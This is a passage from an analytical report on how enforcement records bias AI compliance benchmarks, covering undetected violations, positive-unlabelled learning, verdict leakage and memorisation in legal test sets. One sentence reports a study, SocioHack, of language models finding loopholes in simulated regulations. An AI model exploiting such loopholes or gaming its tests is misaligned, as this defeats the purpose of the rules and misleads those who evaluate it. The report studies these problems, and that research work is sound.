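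A developer who used only SEC cases would therefore get a different sample of misconduct from one who used only class actions, and neither sample would be complete. Donelson, Kartapanis and colleagues advise researchers to combine both sources after screening out weak cases, in *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement*. The combined sample would miss fewer frauds, but it would still omit any that neither the SEC nor any shareholder noticed.

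According to Cooley's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results* for FY2025 (2026), the SEC disclosed for the first time how many investigations of possible violations it had closed without bringing a case. There were 1,095 in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. In the same year, the agency brought 303 standalone actions, which exclude routine cases over missing filings and follow-ups to earlier rulings. Some of the closed investigations surely involved lawful conduct, but the agency hasn't published enough about them to show how many.

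### When enforcement priorities change

The second filter also changes over time. Choi (2020), in *Measuring the Impact of SEC Enforcement Decisions*, proposes tracking the number of SEC actions and their ratio to class actions to see how the agency's choices shift. The SEC's numbers have since fallen sharply:

| Fiscal year | Standalone SEC actions |
|---|---:|
| 2024 | about 430 |
| 2025 | 303 |
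| 2026 | 235 |

The 2024 figure is calculated from the 30% fall that Cooley reports. The others come from the SEC's results for fiscal 2025 (SEC, 2026) and fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026). Total actions also fell, from 456 to 348 in the latest year. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, partners at the law firm Sidley Austin, had already called 456 the lowest number in at least 20 years. The standalone figures are the better comparison because the 2025 total includes 84 actions over missing filings, while the 2026 total consists entirely of standalone and follow-up cases.

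Standalone actions thus fell by about 45% in two years. Misconduct could have fallen too, but tips to the agency rose by nearly 19% in fiscal 2025, to a record 53,753, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A tip is only an allegation, so this doesn't prove that violations increased.

The SEC's own explanation is a change of policy. Between fiscal 2022 and the change of leadership, it brought 95 actions, with penalties totaling $2.3 billion, against firms that failed to keep records of "off-channel" communications, such as business messages sent through private apps. The new leadership objects to these cases, along with seven over the registration of crypto firms and six over who counts as a securities dealer. It says that the cases involved no identified direct harm to investors and rest on a misreading of the law. It wants to concentrate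 on fraud.

A bank whose traders arranged deals in unsaved private messages would therefore have been much more likely to enter the enforcement record in 2023 than in 2026, even if the traders behaved the same way in both years. A test set built from the earlier cases would contain many examples of this conduct, all labelled as violations, while one built from the later cases might contain none. The labels are also disputed, because the agency that imposed the penalties now rejects the legal interpretation on which it based them.

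The yearly totals understate this change. More than half of the fiscal 2025 actions came between October 2024 and the presidential inauguration, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results*. The SEC says that fraud cases can take two years or more to produce results, in which case the numbers may recover. Meanwhile, some firms may take more risks because they expect less enforcement, so conduct could get worse while the number of recorded actions falls.

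States and private plaintiffs can take up some of the cases that federal agencies don't pursue. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance services and keeps an index of penalties, counted 69 consumer protection violations in the second half of 2025. Only one came from a federal action, so a benchmark limited to federal cases would miss the other 68, which came from states or private suits.

### Warnings, large fines and appeals

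European privacy decisions show how much depends on what a collection counts as a case. Sun and colleagues drew on a database of 4,206 GDPR decisions that includes decisions without fines. Of the 205 on erasure, about 55% were warnings or criticisms without any financial penalty. A developer who collected erasure cases from a list of fines would miss more than half of them. The missing cases would also be of a particular kind, since authorities tended to issue a warning when the company was a first-time offender, few people were affected and the company cooperated. (The 55% applies to erasure decisions and may not hold for other parts of the GDPR.)

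Which countries dominate the record also depends on whether one counts fines or adds up their value. Spain has by far the most fines in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. By value, Ireland leads with €4.04 billion of about €7.1 billion, or 57%, according to Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the GDPR generally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main base. A benchmark based on real GDPR enforcement could therefore consist largely of Irish decisions about multinational technology firms if it took the biggest fines, or contain many small Spanish cases if it sampled fines at random.

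Large fines also tend to be challenged in court, so a published decision may not be final. Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. On 12 March 2026 a court annulled the fine but confirmed the violations and sent the case back to the authority, as Darapaneni and colleagues report. If a developer removed the case because the fine was annulled, the benchmark would lose a confirmed violation, and relabelling the case as lawful would be worse because the label would be wrong.

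Other appeals may overturn the finding of a violation itself, and then the label should change. A collection that stores only the company's name and the size of the fine can't distinguish the two situations. It would need separate entries for the finding, the penalty and the status of any appeal, with the date someone last checked them.

### Reading a low count

A low count in real records can reflect either good conduct or weak monitoring, as with the 40 published decisions against clinics in the earlier example. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) lists 463 GDPR penalties for 2021 and compares them with a total of about 35 million companies. That total includes companies in Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia, where the GDPR is not national law. Excluding them leaves about 31.5 million companies, or one penalty for every 68,000.

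Counts can mislead even about the direction of change, because companies respond to monitoring. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, model this with a simple rule. If p is the chance of detection and T is the penalty, a company breaks the law when its gain exceeds p × T, the penalty it can expect on average. Write F(p) for the share of companies that offend at a given level of monitoring. The share that authorities catch is then

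D(p) = p × F(p)

Better monitoring raises p but lowers F(p), so the product can go either way. Take 1,000 companies whose possible gains from an offence are spread evenly between zero and €100,000, and a penalty of €100,000:

| | Lax monitoring | Strict monitoring |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of detection | 20% | 80% |
| Expected penalty | €20,000 | €80,000 |
| Companies that offend | 800 | 200 |
| Offenders caught | 160 | 160 |
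| Offenders not caught | 640 | 40 |

Lax and strict monitoring both produce 160 cases a year, but the offenders in the record are a small part of a much larger group under lax monitoring and most of a small group under strict monitoring. At a detection chance of 50%, half the companies would offend and the authority would catch 250 of them. If it then raised the chance to 80%, its caseload would drop by more than a third because fewer companies would offend.

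Buechel and Muehlheusser also show that two levels of monitoring may catch the same number of offenders. An inspector who is rewarded for that number and has no personal wish to reduce offending will choose the lower, cheaper level, which leaves more offenders uncaught. The model assumes that companies know roughly how likely they are to be caught. If they had no idea, better monitoring would deter them less, and the number caught would be more likely to rise as monitoring improved.

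To settle which regime a country has, someone has to observe conduct or monitoring separately, because more enforcement data of the same kind would not be enough. This is feasible for cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking, because anyone can open a website and look for a way to refuse. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) measured how many banners lacked that option in each country and compared the results with 287 enforcement cases that mention cookies. Few violations are so easy to observe from outside; a researcher can't, for example, check from a browser whether a clinic has sold its patient list.

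### Are the gravest cases the right ones?

A regulator with limited staff ought to put the worst violations first, and many regulators say they do. The SEC says its recent cases focused on "serious and consequential violations". The European warnings over erasure also fit this pattern, as the milder cases tended to end without a fine. If authorities mostly filter out trivial cases, that might help a benchmark developer, because few buyers care whether an assessor spots a reply that was two days late.

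This argument is good provided that severity decides which cases go forward and the buyer wants the system to find severe violations. A hospital that wants to avoid repeating other hospitals' worst privacy failures could reasonably test an assessor on published settlements. The record is even better suited to a bank that wants to predict which practices will bring an SEC action, because past actions are examples of what it wants to predict. Those actions would have to be recent, since a system tuned to the cases of 2023 would exaggerate the risk from unsaved messages in 2026.

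Severity is only one factor in whether an authority pursues a violation. About half of the HIPAA complaint investigations that ended in 2024 were closed for lack of evidence. An authority may therefore drop a serious violation that left no documents and pursue a milder one with a clear email trail. An agency's view of what is serious also changes with its leadership, as the $2.3 billion in penalties over unsaved messages illustrates.

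The argument is weakest for detection, because officials can pick the most serious cases only from those they know about. There is some evidence that large frauds are harder to hide. Dyck and colleagues found that people with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the costliest cases. Journalists played a larger role in big cases, where a scoop is worth the effort. But all the frauds in the study eventually came to light. Konisky and Reenock estimate that regulators missed facilities that were high-priority violators, the group that a policy of pursuing the worst offenders is supposed to reach.

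## Does the absence of a penalty mean compliance?

Test sets built on enforcement cases need examples of lawful conduct as well as violations. The easiest examples to collect are cases where nobody imposed a penalty, but some of these may be undetected violations. Konisky and Reenock, for example, estimate that regulators overlooked some polluters.

### What a "compliant" label can rest on

A developer might label a clinic's conduct "compliant" for any of these reasons:

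| What happened | Example | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Someone verified that the conduct was lawful | A court rules that the clinic may share patient lists with a transport firm | A decision on this conduct under this rule |
| An authority investigated and dropped the case | Investigators can't establish who received the list | Missing proof, or a shortage of staff |
| Nobody examined the conduct | No patient ever complained | Only the general rate of compliance |
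| Someone praised the conduct in public | The clinic wins a privacy award | An opinion, perhaps based on the clinic's own account |

Only the court ruling supports a label as well as a recorded violation does. The ruling covers just the conduct the court examined, so the same clinic might still be selling its list to someone else.

A dropped investigation is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because authorities tend to investigate where they already suspect something. Suppose 10% of all clinics break a rule, but half of the 100 clinics under investigation do. If the authority can prove 60% of those violations, it penalises 30 clinics and drops 70 cases. Twenty of those 70 clinics, or 29%, did break the rule. A clinic whose case was dropped is therefore almost three times as likely to have broken the rule as a clinic picked at random from all clinics.

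Public praise may involve no check at all, as with the company web page behind the Tesla example in OmniCompliance-100K's search prompt.

Nobody has examined most unpenalised cases. Labelling them all lawful can badly distort a score even if only a small share of the labels are wrong, as the example of 10,000 cases below shows. There is still a reasonable argument for doing so, because nearly all of the labels will be right if violations are rare.

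### Positive-unlabelled data

Machine learning researchers call data of this kind positive-unlabelled. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, define it as data in which some positive cases are labelled and any other case could be positive or negative. For a compliance assessor, "positive" means a violation. Their examples include medical records, which list diagnosed diseases, so a patient without a diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give an example closer to compliance, in which users of a social network report some profiles for illegal content, but unreported profiles may also break the law.

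The simplest way to handle such data is to count every unlabelled case as negative. Bekker and Davis call this assumption naive and obviously false, but note that people often make it because it lets them use standard methods. Anyone who scores an assessor against a list of fines and treats all other cases as lawful makes the same assumption.

Many methods instead assume that the confirmed violations are a random draw from all violations. In symbols,

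Pr(caught | violation, facts of the case) = Pr(caught | violation) = c

where c is the detection likelihood. It has to be the same for a clinic that advertises to its patients and one that quietly sells their details.

If the assumption holds, the caught violations resemble the uncaught ones, so a system's recall on the caught violations is a fair estimate of its recall on all of them. A model trained to predict penalties will also rank cases in the right order, because each case's chance of a penalty is its chance of being a violation multiplied by the same constant c. Precision still cannot be estimated without further information, because it depends on how many of the flagged but unpenalised cases are violations.

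Enforcement breaks the assumption, because detection, pursuit and publication can each favour some kinds of violation over others. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled examples are often "easier to obtain or more obviously positive". For example, whether a patient gets a diagnosis depends on the severity of the symptoms and the patient's social and economic position.

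A weaker assumption is that the chance of being caught may vary, but only with facts in the data. If the data include the type of violation and the region, a researcher can allow for differences in detection between types and regions. But a written case rarely mentions whether the clinic had a resentful bookkeeper or the local enforcement office was short of staff. Teisseyre and colleagues consider modelling impossible when detection depends on such missing facts, unless someone can supply them.

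They also devised a test of the assumption that confirmed violations are a random draw from all violations. The researcher trains a model to tell labelled cases from unlabelled ones, then combines the confirmed violations with the unlabelled cases that the model scores as most suspicious, until the group is as large as the estimated total number of violations. The researcher then repeatedly draws random samples from this group. If the confirmed violations differ from the group more than the random samples do, they are probably not a random draw.

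This test has two weaknesses when applied to enforcement data. The researcher needs an estimate of how many violations there are, and that number is usually unknown. The group of likely violations also comes from a model trained on caught violations, so the group may leave out kinds of violation that nobody has ever caught. The data could then pass the test despite severe bias.

### Ten thousand cases, scored twice

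Suppose 10,000 cases include 1,000 violations, and the regulator caught 330 of them, which is about the estimated detection rate for corporate fraud. An assessor flags 80% of all violations and 5% of lawful cases. Assume first that the caught violations are a random sample of all violations, so the assessor flags 80% of them too.

| | Cases | Flagged | Label in the test set |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Caught violations | 330 | 264 | Violation |
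| Undetected violations | 670 | 536 | Lawful |
| Lawful cases | 9,000 | 450 | Lawful |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,250 | |

Of the assessor's 1,250 flags, 264 + 536 = 800 are violations, so its true precision is 800 / 1,250 = 64%. Only 264 of those 800 are labelled as violations in the test set, so its measured precision is 264 / 1,250 = 21%.

The assessor's actual false-positive rate is 450 / 9,000 = 5%. In the test set, however, 670 + 9,000 = 9,670 cases are labelled lawful, and the assessor flags 536 + 450 = 986 of them, so its measured rate is 986 / 9,670, or about 10%. More than half of these apparent false alarms are violations that the regulator missed. Only recall is correct, at 264 / 330 = 80%.

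Only 7% of the "lawful" labels are wrong, but they reduce the apparent precision to a third of the true figure. A good assessor flags most of the mislabelled cases, and the test counts those correct flags as false positives.

Suppose a regulator catches 330 of 1,000 violations, and AI systems are scored against its records. A perfect assessor would flag all 1,000 violations and nothing else, yet appear to have a precision of 33%. A system that flagged only the 330 caught cases would score 100% on both precision and recall while missing two thirds of the violations.

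A less extreme imitator can also outscore the better detector. Suppose a developer trains a second assessor on past penalties, and it learns the signs of a case that gets caught, such as an angry customer. It flags 90% of the caught violations (297), 10% of the undetected ones (67) and 5% of the lawful cases (450), or 814 cases in total.

| | Detector, true | Imitator, true | Detector, in the test | Imitator, in the test |
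|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 80% | 36% | 80% | 90% |
| Precision | 64% | 45% | 21% | 36% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The detector finds more than twice as many violations as the imitator, with the same rate of real false alarms. But the imitator does better on all three measures in the test, so a buyer who relied on the test would choose the wrong system.

Some researchers allow that an answer missing from the list may be right. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) presents SocioHack, a benchmark that tests whether models find loopholes in simulated regulations. An answer that matches no documented loophole lowers a model's precision but also raises its "Novel True Positive Rate".

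If someone knows how many violations went undetected, arithmetic can undo the distortion. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive this formula:

true false-positive rate = (apparent rate − a × recall) / (1 − a)

Here a is the share of violations among the cases without a penalty, which is 670 / 9,670, or 6.9%. With an apparent rate of 10.2% and recall of 80%, the formula gives the true rate of 5%.

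The answer depends heavily on a. The formula would give 8.9% if the researcher believed there were 500 violations in total instead of 1,000, and 0.6% if the researcher believed there were 1,500. The assessor could look careless or nearly faultless depending on a number that isn't in the enforcement record.

The formula also relies on an accurate recall figure, which the test gives only if the caught violations are a random sample of all violations. If the assessor flags 80% of the caught violations but only half of the undetected ones, because those are harder to recognise, it finds 264 + 335 = 599 of the 1,000 violations. Its true recall is then about 60%, although the test still gives 80%.

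Measured recall can also be too low if some of the recorded violations were lawful. If 33 of the 330 were lawful, like the Mixtral case in OmniCompliance-100K, the original assessor's measured recall would drop to 72.5%, because the assessor would correctly pass most of those 33. Jain and colleagues give a version of the formula for this situation, but it also requires the share of false labels.

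Violations missing from the record make a good assessor look worse than it is, while counting unverified suspicions as violations can make a bad one look better. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large bank. When a fraud model flags an application, the bank blocks it and so never learns whether it was fraudulent. It is common to treat such flags as confirmed fraud when training the next model. The researchers simulated this over four rounds, setting each model to a false-positive rate of 5% according to the labels it had. By the last round, the actual false-positive rate for applicants in the older age group was 30%, up from 8% in the first. A compliance department would run the same risk if it added its assessor's unchecked flags to its list of known violations.

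### Waiting for late discoveries

Some violations lack a penalty only because nobody has found them yet. In *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the delay between the year each fraud happened and the year regulators announced it, for companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2003 to 2020.

Only about 30% of the frauds came out in the year they were committed. On the main board, the largest of the three markets studied, half took at least two years to come out, and the longest delay was 16 years. Anyone who collected labels at the end of a given year would have counted most of that year's frauds as honest accounts, including many that regulators exposed soon afterwards.

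After eight years, 2.2% of the frauds were still undetected. The researchers therefore trusted a clean label only if it was at least eight years old. They applied this rule to the lawful cases in their test data but did not change the training data, which still contained hidden frauds.

They trained the model with a method that allows for frauds mislabelled as clean, but not for clean cases mislabelled as fraud. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen clean case (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The method raised AUC from 0.743 to 0.782 on the main board, where delays were longest, and by less than 0.02 on the other two markets. Even the main-board gain is only about as large as its margin of error.

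The eight-year rule deals well with delay, but the 2.2% can easily mislead. It is a share of the frauds that regulators eventually announced, so it leaves out frauds that are never found. It also leaves out recent frauds with long delays, which had not come out when the researchers collected the data. In the example of 10,000 cases, suppose that the 330 caught violations came to light on the Chinese timetable. After eight years, about seven of them would still be undiscovered. The rule would also treat the labels on all 670 violations that are never caught as reliable.

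The rule also limits the lawful cases to old ones, while the frauds can come from any year, so a model might gain points by telling old accounts from recent ones. For newer laws, the rule leaves almost no lawful cases to test on. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so in December 2026 only conduct from about its first six months would qualify, and no conduct under the AI Act would.

### What the labels can reveal

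A researcher can build the chance of a missed violation into the model instead of waiting. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this with confidential data from the Greek tax authority. The data cover 550 firms in a part of the energy market that the authority had prioritised for inspection in 2023. Inspectors had confirmed violations at 37 of them. The other 513 are labelled zero, whether inspectors found nothing or never inspected them.

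The model has what statisticians call one-sided label noise. A confirmed fraud is always a fraud, but a firm with a zero may be honest or may have escaped. Write p for a firm's risk of fraud and η (eta) for the share of frauds that go unrecorded, which is one minus the detection likelihood. Then

Pr(confirmed) = (1 − η) × p

Pr(fraud | not confirmed) = η × p / (1 − (1 − η) × p)

The second formula shows how much a clean record lowers the estimated risk of fraud. If a firm's estimated risk is 50% and 20% of frauds go unrecorded, a clean record lowers the risk to 17%. If 67% go unrecorded, as in the example of 10,000 cases, it lowers the risk only to 40%.

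The model is Bayesian, so the researchers start with a plausible range for each unknown and use the data to narrow it. The data can narrow η only so far, because the labels, like the 40 published decisions against clinics, determine only a product, here (1 − η) × p. Suppose that 60% of firms of the most suspicious type have a confirmed fraud. Then η could be anything from zero, if only the confirmed firms are fraudulent, to 40%, if all firms of this type are.

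An outside fact can narrow this range. If someone knew that at least 90% of these firms were fraudulent, η would have to lie between 33% and 40%. Bourazas and colleagues call such a fact an anchor condition. They consider it plausible that some firms in tax audits are almost certain to be fraudulent, but acknowledge that no one can verify this from the labels.

If η is the same for every firm, it scales all the risks equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, so an authority that only has to decide which firms to inspect next may not need to know η.

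Simulations with known answers support this. Each simulated dataset had 400 firms and 45 frauds, of which 15 were hidden, so η, the share of frauds that were hidden, was 33%. When the researchers hid the 15 at random, the model ranked firms well, with an AUC of 0.948. But its average estimate of η was only 19%, and it estimated that seven frauds were hidden.

In another set of simulations, the researchers made the least suspicious frauds the most likely to stay hidden. This is closer to real enforcement, and it violates the model's assumption that η is the same for everyone. Overall AUC fell only to 0.906, but the estimate of hidden frauds fell to between four and five, and the model's 80% range for η contained the true value in only 2% of simulations. The count of undetected violations was therefore less reliable under this kind of selection, which is also when it is most needed.

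For the Greek firms, the model estimated η at 14% (90% range: 3% to 28%) and the number of frauds hidden among the 513 unconfirmed firms at about five. Given the simulations, that may well be too low. The researchers had also chosen a starting range that favoured successful detection, because the tax authority told them its checks catch more violations than they miss.

The ranking has better support. The researchers relabelled each of the 37 known offenders in turn as a zero, and 95% of the time the model placed it among the 37 most suspicious unconfirmed firms. This shows only that the model can find frauds like those already caught. The results for the six unconfirmed firms it ranked highest are more telling, although only two had been reinspected. The authority had already reinspected those two for its own reasons and found violations at both, though they had counted as zeros in the data.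 It selected the other four for follow-up.

### Biased inspectors and the models trained on their work

Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on a biased regulator's cases can share the regulator's bias or reverse it, depending on how the developer treats the cases that nobody examined.

Rambachan and Roth's main example is police searches. Officers search people they think are likely to be carrying something illegal, judging partly by behaviour that is never recorded in the data, and biased officers need less suspicion to search African Americans. The more biased the officers are, the more low-risk African Americans they search, and the smaller the share of their searches of African Americans that find anything. A model trained only on the searches therefore learns to rate African Americans as less risky than it would if the officers had been fair. Rambachan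 and Roth call this bias reversal. If the developer instead keeps everyone in the data and records those not searched as carrying nothing, the model inherits the bias.

The same thing can happen with inspections. Suppose 20 of 100 city clinics and 20 of 100 rural clinics break a rule. Inspectors distrust rural clinics and visit all 100, but visit only the 20 city clinics they find most suspicious.

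| | City clinics | Rural clinics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual violators | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Clinics inspected | 20 | 100 |
| Violators found | 12 | 20 |
| Violation rate among inspected clinics | 60% | 20% |
| Violation rate if uninspected clinics count as lawful | 12% | 20% |

The rural and city clinics are equally compliant, but a model trained only on the inspected clinics would predict that rural clinics are three times safer than city ones. If the training data also counted the uninspected clinics as lawful, the model would predict that rural clinics are riskier.

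Rambachan and Roth tested their argument on records of New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. They discarded the results of some searches to simulate officers with different degrees of bias, then trained models on the resulting data. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained only on the remaining searches placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while the model that treated the discarded searches as having found nothing placed more African Americans in that half.

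Their theory allows for officers who choose unfairly whom to search, but assumes that they don't plant evidence or ignore it. Compliance inspections may not meet that condition, since the result can depend on who inspects, as it did in Florida's restaurants. If inspectors also look harder at the clinics they distrust, the results are biased, and even a model trained only on inspected clinics could reproduce the inspectors' prejudice.

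## How a written case differs from a live situation

A test built on enforcement decisions could overrate an assessor even if the regulator caught every violation and published every decision, because a written decision is easier to judge than the situation it describes. Officials write it after an investigation, when they know the outcome, and they set out the facts that support their decision.

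An assessor in daily use may get much rawer material than a written case, such as activity logs in which nobody has marked the relevant lines. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that search such logs for insider threats, and others that connect scattered company records to check how a firm handles personal data.

### One decision, a month earlier

The University of Kentucky case in OmniCompliance-100K, in which a civil rights office found sex discrimination, shows how much an investigation adds. The published version already presents the two decisive facts together, the student's pregnancy and her removal from the training programme.

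The invented records below describe a case similar to the one in the Kentucky file, but at another university and a month before the student complains.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Email from the student to the coordinator | A request to swap two sessions because of "appointments" |
| Attendance sheet | Four absences, when the handbook allows three |
| Form at the student health service | A due date in June |
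| Message from the coordinator to a colleague | "The timing isn't going to work for her this year" |
| Enrolment system | Status "withdrawn", reason "attendance" |
| Last year's attendance sheets | Two students missed five sessions and stayed |

The handbook gives a lawful reason for the removal. The case for discrimination depends on comparing this student with the two from last year, and on whether the coordinator knew about the pregnancy, which no record shows. An investigator would interview the coordinator. An assessor with only these files should probably say that someone needs to do so, but OmniCompliance-100K allows only "permitted" or "prohibited". The assessor would also have to pick these six records out of thousands about other students.

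Hindsight in the choice of facts means a writer includes a fact because it later turned out to matter, as with the pregnancy. Verdict leakage means the wording reveals the decision, as a phrase like "failed to accommodate her" does even to a reader who knows no law. Memorisation means the model recalls the answer because the case and its outcome were in its training data.

Any of these can occur without the others. A neutral account of an obscure case can contain a lot of hindsight, the wording of a decision published this morning can reveal the verdict, and a model might recognise a famous case from the raw emails alone.

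### Facts chosen with hindsight

A researcher can measure hindsight by withholding facts that became known only later and seeing how far the score falls. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, did this with 675 cancer drug trials, where the task was to predict which would run to completion.

After a trial ends, the patient number in its public record is the number who actually enrolled, though it looks like part of the plan. Trials that stop early have fewer patients (a median of 96, against 296 for completed trials). A simple statistical model given the full record reached an AUC of 0.716, where 0.5 is chance. Without the patient number, its AUC fell to 0.556, and the number originally planned hardly helped. The AUCs of four language models fell much less without the patient number, by between 0.024 and 0.051.

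Fezzi could separate the planned number from the actual one because the registry keeps every earlier version of a record. An enforcement decision has no earlier version, since nobody wrote up the case before the investigation. The closest substitute would be the original complaint or the documents investigators collected, where those are public.

Raw material is also harder to judge because someone has to find the relevant part. In *GDPR-Bench-Android*, Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025) marked 1,951 GDPR violations in the code of 15 Android apps and asked AI systems which article the code broke. The best system's first answer was right 61.6% of the time when it saw only the offending line, but the best result was 17.4% when systems saw the whole file. Some of that gap may come from files that break several articles at once.

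Even the higher figure is hard to interpret. The researchers' example of ambiguous code is a line that reads a phone's identifier, which could be used for security or for secret tracking. No one can tell which from the line alone. A system that names the "right" article for such a line may only have learned which commands tend to appear in lists of violations.

Whether hindsight makes a test unfair depends on how the buyer will use the assessor. A hospital privacy officer who types in an account of how a ward shares patient lists has already gathered the facts, so published decisions are a reasonable stand-in for that input, though the officer may leave out a fact that an investigator would have asked about. Published decisions are a poor stand-in if the assessor will read a year of the ward's email, because nobody has yet gathered the relevant facts from it.

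### Predicting court decisions, or reading them

Research on predicting court decisions has had the same problem. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and Mcbride, 2023) surveyed more than 150 papers that set out to predict decisions and found that only about 7% did so. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) gives the count as 12 of 171. Many of the other papers used text from the final judgment, which includes the verdict, as their input.

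*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) proposes calling the task "classification" when a system sorts decisions a court has already made, and "forecasting" when it uses only what was available before the judgment. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance in the 2021 study dropped when earlier documents replaced judgment texts. Watson and colleagues point out that such a drop can occur because early documents don't give away the outcome, but also because they may lack facts that the judges later relied on.

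The same limit applies to JURI SAYS, a website that forecasts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. In *JURI SAYS*, Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues base the forecasts on case summaries that the court publishes before it decides, often many years before. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns that these summaries give only a partial account of what the judge considered.

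In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) tried forecasting on a much larger scale, with 102,721 US civil cases. At every new filing, their model estimated whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only documents already on file. It was right 61% of the time. Always predicting that the plaintiff would lose would have been right in 44% of cases. The forecasts did not become more certain as the file grew, once the researchers accounted for case length.

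A compliance assessor doesn't have to predict a judge's decision, so the 61% figure doesn't estimate its accuracy. But a benchmark of enforcement decisions uses the kind of text that Medvedeva and McBride object to, in which officials wrote up the facts together with the verdict. A high score on such text is a classification result and doesn't establish that the assessor would have recognised the violation while it was happening.

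### Wording that gives away the verdict

Watson and colleagues measured how much a model can get from wording alone. They collected 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunal judgments and had models predict whether the worker won, lost or got some other result. The input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. A language model wrote the summaries and was told to leave out the outcome. Even so, at least one of two expert readers found wording that revealed the result in 25.6% of the 1,128 test claims.

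The researchers then took the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best simple model relied on and listed 200 that seemed to disclose the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". They trained and tested the model with and without these phrases:

| Condition | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.1 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested without the giveaways | 60.9 |
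| Trained again without the giveaways | 61.6 |
| Law PhD students with the same input | about 51 |

With 4% of the phrases, the model outscored PhD students who specialise in employment law. That is better evidence of leakage than of legal skill, though the list of giveaway phrases is rough. A language model compiled it, and a law professor who classified a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the model on only 53% of them. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", begins the name of a common wage claim, and a lawyer could properly consider the type of claim. The score of 56.1 therefore probably reflects both leakage and legitimate information.

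A developer can sometimes find leakage without using a model. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) studied benchmarks whose labels come from court registries. One task was to classify Dutch documents as court rulings or advisory opinions. A program that only searched each document's opening for the names of the two categories got 96% right, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

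Ovcharov then blanked out those names. The accuracy of Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while that of Claude Sonnet 5 barely fell. The gap between the best and worst of nine models grew from 0.6 points to 47.6, so the leak had hidden nearly all the difference between them. But the models that kept their scores were using another clue, because the text still included the name of the office that writes the advisory opinions.

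A more direct test for a compliance benchmark is to withhold the rule. If an assessor scores 88% with the rule and 85% without it, reading the rule contributes little, though this may be because the model already knows HIPAA well enough not to need the text. The developer can check by attaching an unrelated rule, such as one on food labelling, to the dental clinic's case. An assessor that applies the attached rule should stop reporting a violation, while one that reacts to phrases like "failed to" will keep reporting it.

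### Cases the model has met before

The usual test for memorisation is to change the names. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) tried this on CaseHOLD, a benchmark of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes what that case decided. When the case names and citations were replaced with fictitious ones, GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728.

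In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) repeated the test on ten newer models and added a test that gave the model only the citation, without the passage. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose the right statement 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so its training had clearly covered many of the cases. But changing the names in the full passages lowered the ten models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so those scores mostly did not depend on recalling the cases.

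This is reassuring for CaseHOLD, because the choice among its five statements depends heavily on the surrounding passage. It is less reassuring for enforcement cases. Thousands of news articles may have repeated the simple verdict behind a famous fine, and a model could recognise the case from its facts even with the names removed. Fezzi found this kind of recognition in the cancer trials. Without the title or registry number, the four models could still supply the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. A benchmark developer could run a similar test by removing a company's name and asking the model who was fined and how much.

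A harder test changes details that affect the answer. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, used SARA, a set of US tax problems. They first asked models to pick out the original wording of a problem from among close paraphrases. After correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%, which suggests that Gemini had seen much of the benchmark. The researchers then altered the problems. These are Gemini's results on yes-or-no questions that involve calculation:

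| Version of the problem | Correct |
|---|---:|
| Original | 99% |
| New figures in the taxpayer's case | 86% |
| New figures in the tax rules | 84% |
| New figures in both | 75% |

On questions without calculation, paraphrasing the case lowered Gemini's score only from 92% to 89%, so a developer who changed only the wording would have missed most of the problem.

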